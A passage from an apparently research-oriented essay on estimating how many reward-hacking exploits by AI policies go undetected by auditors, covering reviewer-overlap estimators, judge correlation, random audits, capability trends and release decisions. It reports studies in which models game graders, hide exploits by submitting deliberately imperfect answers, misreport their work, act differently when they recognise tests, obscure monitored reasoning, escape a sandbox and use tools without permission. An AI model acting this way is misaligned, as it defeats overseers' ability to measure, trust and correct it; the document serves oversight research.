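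Coverage can also differ widely between collections of known exploits. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as detectors on 5,021 examples from six public datasets. Two of the datasets, MALT and TRACE, contain long runs of agents using tools. Among the detectors tested on all six datasets, the four strongest caught a share of exploits that was 25 to 28 percentage points lower in these two than in the others. Quan and colleagues call the comparison descriptive, because the datasets also differ in their tasks, their mix of exploits and how people labelled them. But whichever difference was responsible, a coverage figure from one dataset would give the wrong correction on another.

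### Overlap between reviewers

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them and releasing them. If three quarters of the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about three quarters of all the fish. Auditors can use the same reasoning with two reviewers. If the first finds 50 exploits and the second finds 40, with 30 in common, the first probably found about three quarters of all the exploits. That puts the total at about 67, of which both reviewers missed about 7.

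| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found it | 30 | 20 |
| First reviewer missed it | 10 | Unknown |

The first reviewer found 30 of the second reviewer's 40 exploits, which suggests a coverage of 75%. The estimated total is therefore 50 / 75%, or about 67. This is the Lincoln–Petersen formula:

estimated total = exploits found by the first × exploits found by the second / exploits found by both

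Together the reviewers found 60 different exploits, so the formula implies that they missed about seven. This gives an estimate of the total number of exploits, whereas the earlier comparison of two audits gave only an upper bound on each audit's coverage.

The additional assumption is that exploits found by the second reviewer are no easier for the first to find than any others. Suppose there are 200 exploits, of which 133 look like honest work to both reviewers. The reviewers could find 50 and 40 of the other 67, with 30 in common, and the formula would still give 67. The estimate would be the same if 1,000 exploits looked honest to both reviewers, because exploits that neither can detect don't affect any of the three counts.

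If there are 200 exploits and one reviewer finds 50 of them while another finds 40, about 10 should appear on both lists if the reviewers' finds are independent. An overlap of 30 would therefore show that the reviewers tend to find the same exploits. But an auditor can't calculate the expected overlap without knowing the total number of exploits.

The formula can also give too high a total. If one reviewer reads the code and the other reads only the network logs, their findings may overlap little even if they find nearly every exploit between them. False alarms raise the estimate too, because reviewers are unlikely to make the same ones. If each reviewer in the example also reported ten legitimate outputs as exploits, with none in common, the estimate would rise from 67 to 100.

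With more reviewers, auditors can use an estimator devised by the statistician Anne Chao, which relies on how many exploits only one or two reviewers found. If many exploits have only one finder, there are probably others with none. For a large number of equally skilled reviewers, Chao's estimate of the missed exploits is:

missed exploits ≥ (found by exactly one)² / (2 × found by exactly two)

Suppose many reviewers find 60 exploits between them, of which 24 were found by only one reviewer and 16 by exactly two. Chao's formula gives 24² / (2 × 16), or 18 missed exploits, for a total of at least 78.

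The formula gives a minimum because some exploits may be harder to find than others. If all exploits were equally easy to find, it would be accurate on average. Any variation in difficulty makes the expected number of missed exploits larger than the formula implies. An exploit that nobody can find adds one to the number missed but doesn't change the counts used in the formula, so those counts can't set an upper limit. Chao's method can raise the lower bound from 60 to 78 if the reviewers work independently and raise no false alarms.

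### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Latent-class models use the pattern of agreement among several judges to estimate the exploit rate and each judge's accuracy without human labels. In these models, each output belongs to one of two hidden classes, exploit or legitimate. Fitting a model means finding the exploit rate and the judges' error rates that best explain how often each combination of verdicts occurs.

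Three judges are enough if their errors are independent once we know whether an output is an exploit. Let d be a judge's coverage minus its false-alarm rate. Ameur and colleagues show that the covariance between two judges' verdicts, a measure of how much they agree beyond chance, is then t × (1 − t) multiplied by both judges' values of d. A similar measure for all three judges is t × (1 − t) × (1 − 2t) multiplied by all three values. If we square the three-judge measure and divide it by the product of the three covariances, the values of d cancel, leaving:

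(1 − 2t)² / [t × (1 − t)]

This can be solved for t if every judge does better than chance. Two judges aren't enough, because their verdicts provide only three measurements for five unknowns.

This result does not hold for exploits that no judge can recognise. Suppose 20% of accepted outputs are exploits. Visible exploits make up 5% of accepted outputs, and each judge independently recognises 80% of them. The other 15% look legitimate to every judge. If there are no false alarms, the pattern of verdicts will be the same as if the true exploit rate were 5% and each judge recognised 80% of exploits. The model will estimate those two figures, which are correct only for the visible exploits. It will also fit the data perfectly, so no test of fit will reveal the problem.

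Model judges often make the same mistakes even when each could have got the answer right. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. Ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21. By one statistical measure, their verdicts contained only as much information as those of 3.5 independent judges.

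Stronger judges were more accurate but shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference, as frontier models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. Mixing frontier and open-weight models helped much more, because the correlation between the two groups was only 0.07.

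Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the trusted labels. When judges are right more than 90% of the time, a few wrong labels could account for many of their apparent shared errors. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the labels at random and found that this hardly affected the result for the ten open-weight judges, but those judges already made far more errors. The experiment also used ordinary preferences, so the correlation for exploits could be higher or lower.

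An overlap estimate would be almost useless if two judges' misses had a correlation of 0.56. Suppose there are 100 exploits and each judge recognises 80. Both would recognise about 73 of them, and together they would recognise about 87 and miss 13. The Lincoln–Petersen formula would estimate the total at 80 × 80 / 73, or about 88, which implies that they missed only one.

Auditors could allow for some dependence and report a range. Ameur and colleagues do this in an example where the true success rate is 52.5%. Assuming independence gives an estimate of 50.2%, while allowing for the actual amount of dependence gives a range from 41.3% to 59.7%. But auditors can't tell from the judges' verdicts how much dependence to allow for, so they need other evidence, such as human labels.

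### Auditing a random sample

An auditor who can afford human reviewers can avoid most of these assumptions by having them examine a random sample of accepted outputs, including outputs that no judge flagged. *EvilGenie* assumed that the programs its judge classified as legitimate contained no exploits, and reviewing a random sample of them would have tested this assumption.

The auditor can combine a random sample reviewed by people with a judge's verdicts on all the outputs. Suppose a judge flags 6% of 10,000 accepted outputs. People review 1,000 of them chosen at random and label 80 as exploits, while the judge flagged 62 of the same 1,000. The judge's rate was 1.8 percentage points too low on the sample, so adding 1.8 points to its 6% gives a corrected estimate of 7.8% for all 10,000. This works even with a bad judge, because the sample measures the judge's net error on the policy being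 audited, although a bad judge makes the estimate less precise.

Reviewers can also examine suspicious outputs more often, as long as every output has a known chance of selection above zero. A reviewed output that had a 10% chance of selection counts as ten in the estimate. In a four-agent simulation by Ameur and colleagues, random audits reduced the largest bias from 24.5 percentage points to less than 0.3.

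Auditors also need to decide in advance when to stop, or use an interval designed for repeated checking. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits in which someone recalculated the interval after every output. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of these audits, compared with 99.5% for intervals designed for repeated checking. An auditor who stops as soon as the results look good could easily stop when the interval is wrong.

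### How many human labels a judge can save

Human review is expensive, so it would help if a judge could greatly reduce the number of human labels needed. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge can replace at most half of them if it agrees with the truth no more often than the model it evaluates succeeds at its task. The result covers methods that combine human labels on a random sample with the judge's verdicts to get an unbiased estimate. Even with unlimited verdicts, the best such method needs a share 1 − r² of the labels that would be needed without the judge, where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. When the judge is no more accurate than the model, r² is at most one half.

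In experiments with models from 2024 and earlier, the saving was often much smaller. It exceeded half mainly when the best models judged a far weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Dorner and colleagues note that larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge.

The limit is even more restrictive when exploits are rare. Here the policy's "score" is the share of its accepted outputs that are legitimate, so the limit applies whenever the judge's mistakes are at least as common as exploits. If 4% of accepted outputs are exploits, the limit applies to any judge that misclassifies at least 4% of those outputs. A monitor with the accuracy METR measured, catching 87% of exploits and wrongly flagging 5% of legitimate outputs, would misclassify about 5.3%. By Dorner and colleagues' formula, using it would reduce the number of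 human labels needed for the same precision from 1,000 to about 660.

Using human labels only to calibrate a judge, and then relying on its corrected verdicts, can take more labels than having humans review a sample of the answers directly. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* compared the two methods for 56 pairs of judge and model on multiple-choice questions. Calibrating the judge needed fewer labels in only six pairs, and in none on a second benchmark that included images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as checking a sample of the answers.

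### The auditors' verdict and the truth

A random audit removes the judge's bias and makes the sampling error measurable, but it estimates only how often human reviewers would call an output an exploit. In the earlier example, the true rate was 20% and the judge recognised 30% of the exploits. If people recognise the same 30%, a random audit will also give about 6%. A larger sample would make this figure more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 20%.

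The correction papers mostly treat human labels as the truth, and several state this assumption. Lee and colleagues assume that people can tell whether a response is correct, and the test by Feng and colleagues relies on human labels in the same way. This is reasonable for many ordinary questions and for multiple-choice benchmarks, which have an answer key. But it cannot show how many exploits people fail to recognise, because it assumes there are none.

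*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* corrects for human error using the reviewers' error rates, and a larger audit can't remove the uncertainty about those rates. If they are unknown, one human label per output generally isn't enough to determine the true exploit rate. Repeated or more expert review may reduce human error, but several reviewers can miss the same exploits, as the overlap example showed.

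An auditor could try to measure human coverage by hiding known exploits among the outputs under review. If the reviewers found 15 of 50, their coverage of these exploits would be 30%, and dividing the 6% by 30% would give the correct 20%. But if people write the hidden exploits, they may be easier to recognise than the policy's own, which would make the estimate too low again. Asking the policy to write them would be a better test, but only if it used its best exploits.

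## How the gap changes as policies become more capable

A measured exploit rate depends on both how often the policy exploits its grader and the reference's coverage, which can change from one policy to the next. When readers compare the rates auditors measure for successive generations of models, a falling trend may therefore reflect lower coverage rather than progress.

Without false alarms, the measured rate w is the coverage c times the true rate t, so the gap between the true and measured rates is:

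gap = t − w = (1 − c) × t

This is the share of accepted outputs that are exploits the reference missed.

Suppose an older policy exploits the grader in 10% of its accepted outputs, and the reference recognises 80% of these exploits. A newer policy exploits the grader in 20% of its accepted outputs, but its exploits are harder to recognise, so the reference recognises only 30% of them.

| | Older policy | Newer policy |
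|---|---|---|
| True exploit rate | 10% | 20% |
| Coverage | 80% | 30% |
| Measured exploit rate | 8% | 6% |
| Gap | 2 points | 14 points |

Suppose the true exploit rate doubles from 10% to 20% while coverage, the share of exploits that are detected, falls from 80% to 30%. The measured rate then falls from 8% to 6%. An auditor who sees only the measured rates can't distinguish this from a case where coverage stayed at 80% and the true rate fell from 10% to 7.5%.

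### What a trend proves

The true rate is w / c, so if we number the older policy 1 and the newer policy 2, it changes by a factor of:

t₂ / t₁ = (w₂ / w₁) × (c₁ / c₂)

In the example, this is (6% / 8%) × (80% / 30%), or 2. The formula gives four cases.

| Measured rate | Coverage | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Same or lower | Rises by at least the same factor |
| Rises | Higher or unknown | Could have risen or fallen |
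| Falls | Same or higher | Falls by at least the same factor |
| Falls | Lower or unknown | Could have risen or fallen |

A rise in the measured exploit rate is good evidence that the true rate rose if the auditor used the same reference both times and the newer exploits are no easier to recognise. It is much weaker evidence if the auditor improved the reference between measurements, as METR did by reading every run instead of only the suspicious ones.

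An auditor can show that the true exploit rate fell without knowing the exact coverage. Suppose the measured rate drops from 8% to 6% and coverage of the newer policy's exploits is above 75%. The newer true rate is then below 6% / 75% = 8%. The older true rate was at least 8%, so the true rate fell, whatever the older coverage was.

An auditor can sometimes show that the true exploit rate has risen without knowing what share of the newer policy's exploits the reference recognises. Suppose the older policy's measured rate was 8% and the reference recognised at least half of that policy's exploits. The older policy's true rate was then at most 16%, so a measured rate above 16% for the newer policy would prove a rise. This comparison requires the same tasks and denominator for both policies, and it ignores sampling error.

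### Fixing the exploits that auditors recognise

Developers usually respond to a recognised exploit by repairing the flaw or penalising the behaviour in training. They can't respond directly to an exploit that nobody has recognised, so these fixes tend to lower coverage.

In the example, exploits made up 10% of the older policy's accepted outputs, of which the reference recognised 8 percentage points and missed 2. Suppose the developers eliminate nine tenths of the recognised exploits and the others stay as common as before. The measured rate falls tenfold, from 8% to 0.8%, but the true rate falls less than fourfold, from 10% to 2.8%. Coverage drops from 80% to about 29%, even though the reference hasn't changed, because most of the exploits it could recognise are gone.

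The policy may also replace the exploits it gives up with others. Kouremetis told 22 models not to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the models shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test infrastructure. Kouremetis audited every run individually and could count both kinds of cheating, but an auditor who looked only for web searches would have overstated the improvement.

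That experiment changed only the prompt, but training can have a similar effect. Rogero cites a 2025 paper by Bowen Baker and colleagues on monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Including such a monitor in the training reward can lead a model to obscure its reasoning while still exploiting the grader. A reference that relies on incriminating remarks would then lose coverage, as Bercovich and colleagues' judge did when they withheld the agent's reasoning from it.

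### Which exploits training reinforces

The grader flaw that looks worst in an audit isn't necessarily the one a policy will exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. They trained a small language model on maths problems and used another model to judge whether each answer matched the correct one. Some judges accept absurd answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The paper studied 14 known patterns of this kind.

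A pattern can earn reward only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore measured both frequencies before training and multiplied them:

exposure = how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

One judge accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems. A policy that produced the brace in 4% of the 256 answers in each training step would earn about six rewards per step from it. At 0.3%, it would earn about one reward every two steps. In the main experiment, no pattern that started below about 1.9 rewards per step became a successful exploit by the researchers' criterion.

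The original policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples that included them, varying their frequency between runs. The policy then exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest acceptance rate from the judge in only six.

A judge's accuracy on fixed examples was a poor guide to how easily the policy could exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. The more accurate judge accepted a lone brace as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. Accuracy is averaged over the answers the testers collected, while training moves the policy towards answers that the judge gets wrong. If a policy learned to answer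 every problem with a lone brace, the more accurate judge would be wrong about 63% of the time.

Lyu and colleagues also simulated repairs by making the judge reject one pattern in each of four runs. In two runs, they blocked the pattern the judge accepted most often, but the policy had been exploiting a different pattern and still exploited that one. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first, and it moved to another with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps in a run of 300.

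The same reasoning suggests how training against a reference could lower coverage. If recognised exploits earn no reward, an exploit's reward depends on how often the policy produces it, how often the grader accepts it and how often the reference misses it. Suppose a policy produces exploit A in 4% of outputs and exploit B in 1%, and the grader accepts both every time. If the reference misses 5% of A and 90% of B, A earns reward in 0.2% of outputs and B in 0.9%. Training would initially reward B more than four times as often as A, even though the policy started out producing A more often.

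Lyu and colleagues did not test this extension. Their problems had whole-number answers, so a separate checker could reliably identify wrong ones, and they did not measure a fall in coverage. They also tested only one small policy and known patterns, and a larger policy may discover others.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so an accepted exploit is reinforced more strongly when most of the other answers fail. A more capable policy solves more of the old problems honestly, which should weaken the reinforcement of exploits there, but developers are likely to train it on harder problems.

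### Exploits that take more skill or time to recognise

More capable policies can also produce exploits that take more expertise to recognize. If a policy works in a field that few people know well, reviewers could miss its exploits even if it does nothing to hide them.

Some policies try to hide their exploits. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An auditor who searched for unusually high scores, as METR did in 2025, could easily miss this exploit.

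A simpler problem is that longer outputs leave more to check. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. Each agent could see tests of individual features but not a second set that used the features together. The visible test suites averaged 53 tests for the smallest programs and 54 for the largest, even though the reference implementations of the largest were about nine times as long.

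Agents passed nearly all of the visible tests but often failed the hidden ones. For every tenfold increase in program size, the gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points among the worst tenth of runs. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation. In one deliberate exploit, an agent submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

*SpecBench* shows that a grader can become less informative as programs grow, but it doesn't measure what happens to a reference. The evidence about references comes from the judges described earlier, which did much worse on long runs than short ones. If newer policies work for longer on each task, coverage could fall even if they use the same kinds of exploit as before.

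### Policies that recognise tests

A policy may exploit the grader less often when it recognises a test. A reference could then recognise every exploit in the test and still give a rate far below the one in ordinary use. If r is the exploit rate in the test divided by the rate in ordinary use, then:

measured rate = c × r × exploit rate in ordinary use

If r is 20%, perfect coverage in the test gives the same measured rate as missing four in five exploits in ordinary use.

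*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, in which one line was added to the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

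The line also changes the apparent progress between the two versions. Fable 5.2 cheats about 87% less often than Fable 5.1 with the line, but only about 40% less often without it. An auditor who used the prompt with the line would more than double the apparent improvement, even with a perfect reference.

This work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It used one environment and one change to the prompt, chosen because it had looked the most informative in earlier tests. The line is far more explicit than the clues a policy would usually have. The post's author originally called Fable 5.2 "Very, Very Paranoid" in the title, but changed the title after a reader's comment because they were no longer sure the description was true.

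Even without the added line, Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs on a benchmark peralice was developing, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But it exploited a flawed grader in an existing task from another benchmark, and peralice judged that it exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. This difference would make sense if Fable 5.2 can tell planted opportunities from accidental flaws, but one task is little evidence for that.

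The same tests show how a policy's explanations can mislead a reviewer. When an automatic grader marked a few of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, peralice at first thought the grader had a bug, because the model explained its work convincingly. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its code, in ways that materially changed what the solution did.

Anthropic has broader evidence that its models recognise tests. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company examined its models' internal states during automated audits and found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate,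 nobody can calculate r.

### Policies that follow the grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied a tendency that could contribute to all of these problems. They call a policy reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeking policy behaves just like one that shares the developers' aims, so an auditor who looked only at its behaviour would find no exploits.

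To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, using a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task.

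They did this early and late in a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference in honesty between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points in the early model to 78 in the late one. The late model was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. An auditor who tested only under the first belief would have seen an improvement.

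Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as whether code uses single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly followed the grader as training progressed, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. They examined several other explanations, including that later models had simply absorbed the documents better, and found that none accounted for the results.

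A reward-seeking policy could lower coverage without planning to deceive auditors. It would tend to drop exploits it believed the grader penalised and keep those it expected the grader to reward, so the exploits that auditors recognise would be among the first to disappear. This is an inference from the experiment, which measured neither exploit rates nor coverage. The experiment also used versions of o3 that had no safety training, so its results don't describe the released model.

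Tests for reward-seeking can be unreliable. When a prompt made it obvious that the grader and the users preferred different code, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through fine-tuning partly to avoid this problem.

### Why the gap does not have to grow

Hamin and Edelman warn that cheating may become a larger threat to evaluations if more capable models also get better at finding new ways to cheat. The gap formula does not itself imply that coverage falls as policies improve. Some references, such as a log of every access to a planted file, keep their coverage however capable the policy is. Others may improve as fast as the policies do, since a model that can write a subtle exploit may also be able to recognise one.

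*Which Loopholes Get Found?* shows that judges are improving, but unevenly. One recent judge, Qwen3.6-35B, accepted a lone brace as a correct answer on 84.7% of problems. Another, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5% of problems. Lyu and colleagues calculated that even the patterns it accepted would earn too little reward to be worth testing in training. This is a large improvement against known exploits, but it doesn't show how the judge would handle new ones.

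The gap can also shrink because the true rate falls. If exploits make up 1% of a policy's accepted outputs, the gap cannot exceed one percentage point even if the reference misses all of them. In the earlier example, developers eliminated nine tenths of the recognised exploits. Coverage fell from 80% to 29%, but the gap stayed at 2 points because the missed exploits were no more common than before. The gap can therefore be small even when coverage is low, but the auditor can't tell from the measured rate alone whether it is.

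Auditors can also apply better references to old runs, as Meerkat did when it found exploits that earlier audits of Cybench had missed. A re-audit can raise the lower bound for an older policy long after its release, but the newest policy has been audited only with today's references. Cancer registries have a similar problem, because some diagnoses reach them late, so the most recent years look better than they were.

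Suppose an audit of an older policy finds an exploit rate of 8%, and a re-audit with a better reference raises this to 9.5%. If the newer policy's first audit uses the same better reference and finds 6%, the fair comparison is between 9.5% and 6%. This removes the effect of the change in references, but the newer policy's exploits may still be harder to recognise. An auditor who keeps complete logs can repeat the comparison whenever references improve. If the newer policy's rate then rises much more than the older one's, at least part of the original fall was due to exploits that the earlier audits missed.

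### Measured rates and capability

Rogero reports mixed results on how capability affects exploitation. In Cursor's audit, more capable models generally exploited the grader more often, except among OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* found a similar pattern, except among Claude models. METR recorded a higher rate of detected cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. *SpecBench*, however, found less reward hacking by more capable models.

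The *SpecBench* result needs the most care because Zhao and colleagues define reward hacking as the difference between the pass rates on visible and hidden tests. Weaker models make more honest errors, which can also fail the hidden tests, so the difference could shrink as models improve even if none of them exploited the tests. The figures are therefore not a lower bound on the exploit rate, and their downward trend is weak evidence about how often models exploit the tests.

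The other studies confirm specific behaviour, so false alarms are less of a problem, but the share of cheating they catch is unknown. The UK's AI Security Institute found attempted cheating in 14.1% of GPT-5.4's runs on cyber tasks, 11.4% of GPT-5.5's and 12.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, according to a Chinese-language article by 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 runs and GPT-5.5 in 54, out of 475 each, a difference that could easily be chance. Even if it isn't, the true rates would be about the same if the share of cheating caught fell from 80% to 65%. A fall of that size is quite possible, because the institute found that neither asking the models nor reading their reasoning reliably revealed cheating.

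The institute also concluded that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, as well as on capability. Gray Swan's results from December 2026 fit this view. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest cheating rates. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives a rate of 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. Both Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than the open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot. Comparing models from different companies therefore mixes the effect of capability with differences in training.

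Comparing a model before and after further training avoids much of this problem. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested four pairs of open models in eight settings with simple opportunities to exploit the grader. In each pair, developers had produced the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. In one setting, the model had to complete several tasks, including summarising an article whose file was empty. Inventing a summary without reporting that the file was empty counted as an exploit.

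The average exploit rate rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% of its original value. It rose much more in the coding settings than elsewhere. Because simple rules identified the exploits, coverage of these exploits probably changed little between the two models in each pair, so the rise is probably real by the trend rule. Part of it reflects greater ability, since some of the original models struggled to get far enough in the more complicated settings to exploit anything.

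Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues chose exploits that weak models could carry out so they could compare models of very different ability. They acknowledge that this may have limited their ability to catch more complex exploits by frontier models. If the training also taught the models these more complex exploits, the real increase was larger than the measured one.

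## Which safety decisions a lower bound can support

A lower bound on a policy's true exploit rate can justify withholding approval, but not granting it. Suppose a developer sets a tolerance, the highest exploit rate it will accept among the outputs it will rely on. If the lower bound is above the tolerance, the policy fails, because missed exploits can only make the true rate higher than the bound. If the lower bound is below the tolerance, the policy hasn't yet passed, because missed exploits could still put the true rate above the tolerance.

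In the earlier example, reviewers confirmed 60 of 1,000 accepted outputs as exploits and certified 700 others as sound, so the true rate is between 6% and 30%. The policy therefore fails a 3% tolerance and passes a 35% tolerance. We can't tell whether it meets a 10% tolerance, because the true rate could be above or below 10%.

If the reviewers confirmed another 41 exploits among the 240 undecided outputs, the lower bound would rise to 10.1% and the policy would fail. For the policy to pass, they would have to certify at least 200 of the 240 as free of exploits. Finding nothing suspicious in the 240 would still leave the upper bound at 30%.

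Sampling error can change the answer when the decision also covers the policy's future outputs. If the 1,000 outputs are a random sample, the 95% range for the policy's exploit rate is about 4.6% to 33%. With a tolerance of 5%, a developer should reject this batch as training data but can't yet conclude that the policy's rate exceeds 5%. With a tolerance of 32%, the developer can accept the batch but can't yet conclude that the policy's rate is within tolerance. The answers for tolerances of 3%, 10% and 35% stay the same.

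### Who has to prove what

Feng and colleagues build the same asymmetry into their statistical test. They start by assuming that the model's failure rate is at or above the tolerance, and certify the model only if the data make that assumption implausible. They fix in advance the chance of certifying an unsafe model, for example at 5%, and then try to make the chance of refusing a safe one as low as they can.

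The test compares a judge's measured rate with a threshold that depends on the judge's coverage c and false-alarm rate f:

threshold = f + (c − f) × tolerance

Suppose the tolerated exploit rate is 10% and a judge flags 6% of accepted outputs, with no false alarms. If the judge recognises 80% of exploits, the threshold for the flagged rate is 8%, and the policy is below it. If the judge recognises 30%, the threshold is 3%, and the policy's flagged rate is twice that.

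The test also lowers the threshold to allow for sampling error, most of which usually comes from the estimate of coverage. Suppose the judge has given 10,000 verdicts and the auditor estimates its coverage at 80%. By Feng and colleagues' formula, the measured rate must be below about 6.5% if that estimate comes from 20 known exploits, and below about 5% if it comes from five. The policy with a measured rate of 6% would pass in the first case and fail in the second. An auditor who can't state any minimum for coverage would have to set the threshold at zero, so no measured rate could pass.

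### Harm as well as frequency

A tolerance stated as a rate counts all exploits equally, but some do far more damage than others. Printing a stored answer may waste a customer's afternoon, while breaking into another company's servers could cost millions.

Missed exploits can also cost more than confirmed ones, because nobody repairs them, so the range for harm can be much wider than the range for frequency. Suppose each of the 60 confirmed exploits costs $100 to fix, for a total of $6,000. If the 240 undecided outputs are all exploits and cost the same to fix, the total is $30,000, or five times as much. If those 240 instead go into use and each causes $1,000 of damage, the total is $246,000, or 41 times as much as the original $6,000.

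The exploits a developer misses may be more harmful than the ones it finds, because the skill that lets a policy hide an exploit could also let it do more damage. Some missed exploits are less serious, since a copied solution that works may never harm the person who uses it, but a developer can't assume that the exploits it hasn't seen resemble the ones it has. Meeting a 35% tolerance is therefore not enough if a single exploit could be catastrophic, and one confirmed exploit of that kind can justify withholding approval from a policy whose measured rate is only 0.1%.

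### Decisions that confirmed exploits can settle

Deciding to repair a grader requires the least evidence. One confirmed exploit shows that the grader has a flaw. The developer can fix it without knowing how often policies use it or whether they intended to cheat, since a test that accepts a wrong program needs fixing either way.

Retiring a grader is a more serious step, because the developer can no longer compare new results with old ones, but a high lower bound can still justify it. Cursor found copied fixes in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful runs on SWE-bench Pro. Any copying the audit missed could only strengthen the case against using those scores to measure bug-fixing ability. Keeping a grader because an audit found few exploits, however, requires evidence about what share of the exploits present the audit would have found.

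A developer can also stop a training run on adverse evidence alone. If 6% of the outputs that earn reward are confirmed exploits, training is already reinforcing exploits, whether or not there are others. Sometimes a single incident is enough. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

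OpenAI's statement of the same day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cites the attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Critical is the higher of two capability levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during the development of a model at that level, even if the company has no plans to release it. These developments were enough for OpenAI to slow down without a measured exploit rate. Resuming at full speed is harder to justify, because a month with no detected incidents could mean that the new safeguards work or that an incident went unnoticed.

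Holding back a release follows the same pattern. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described what the company considered high levels of deception. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), the model sometimes did not accurately report what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to reach external tools or services when this could be unsafe.

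These findings cover more than exploits, but the asymmetry still applies. If OpenAI's tests missed some of the model's deception, the case for holding the model back was stronger than the company knew. The decision could have been a mistake only if the findings were false alarms or the standard was too strict. So OpenAI had reason to check the deception it had found, but it did not need to estimate how much it had missed before deciding.

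The same reasoning doesn't work in reverse for a model with good results. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, was found cheating in only 0.8% of runs in Gray Swan's scenarios, but this rate alone couldn't have justified a release, because it puts no upper limit on unrecognised cheating and doesn't show how much harm the model could do.

### Discounting a capability score

Exploits also make it hard to tell what a policy can do. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tried to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But Sol kept cheating. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

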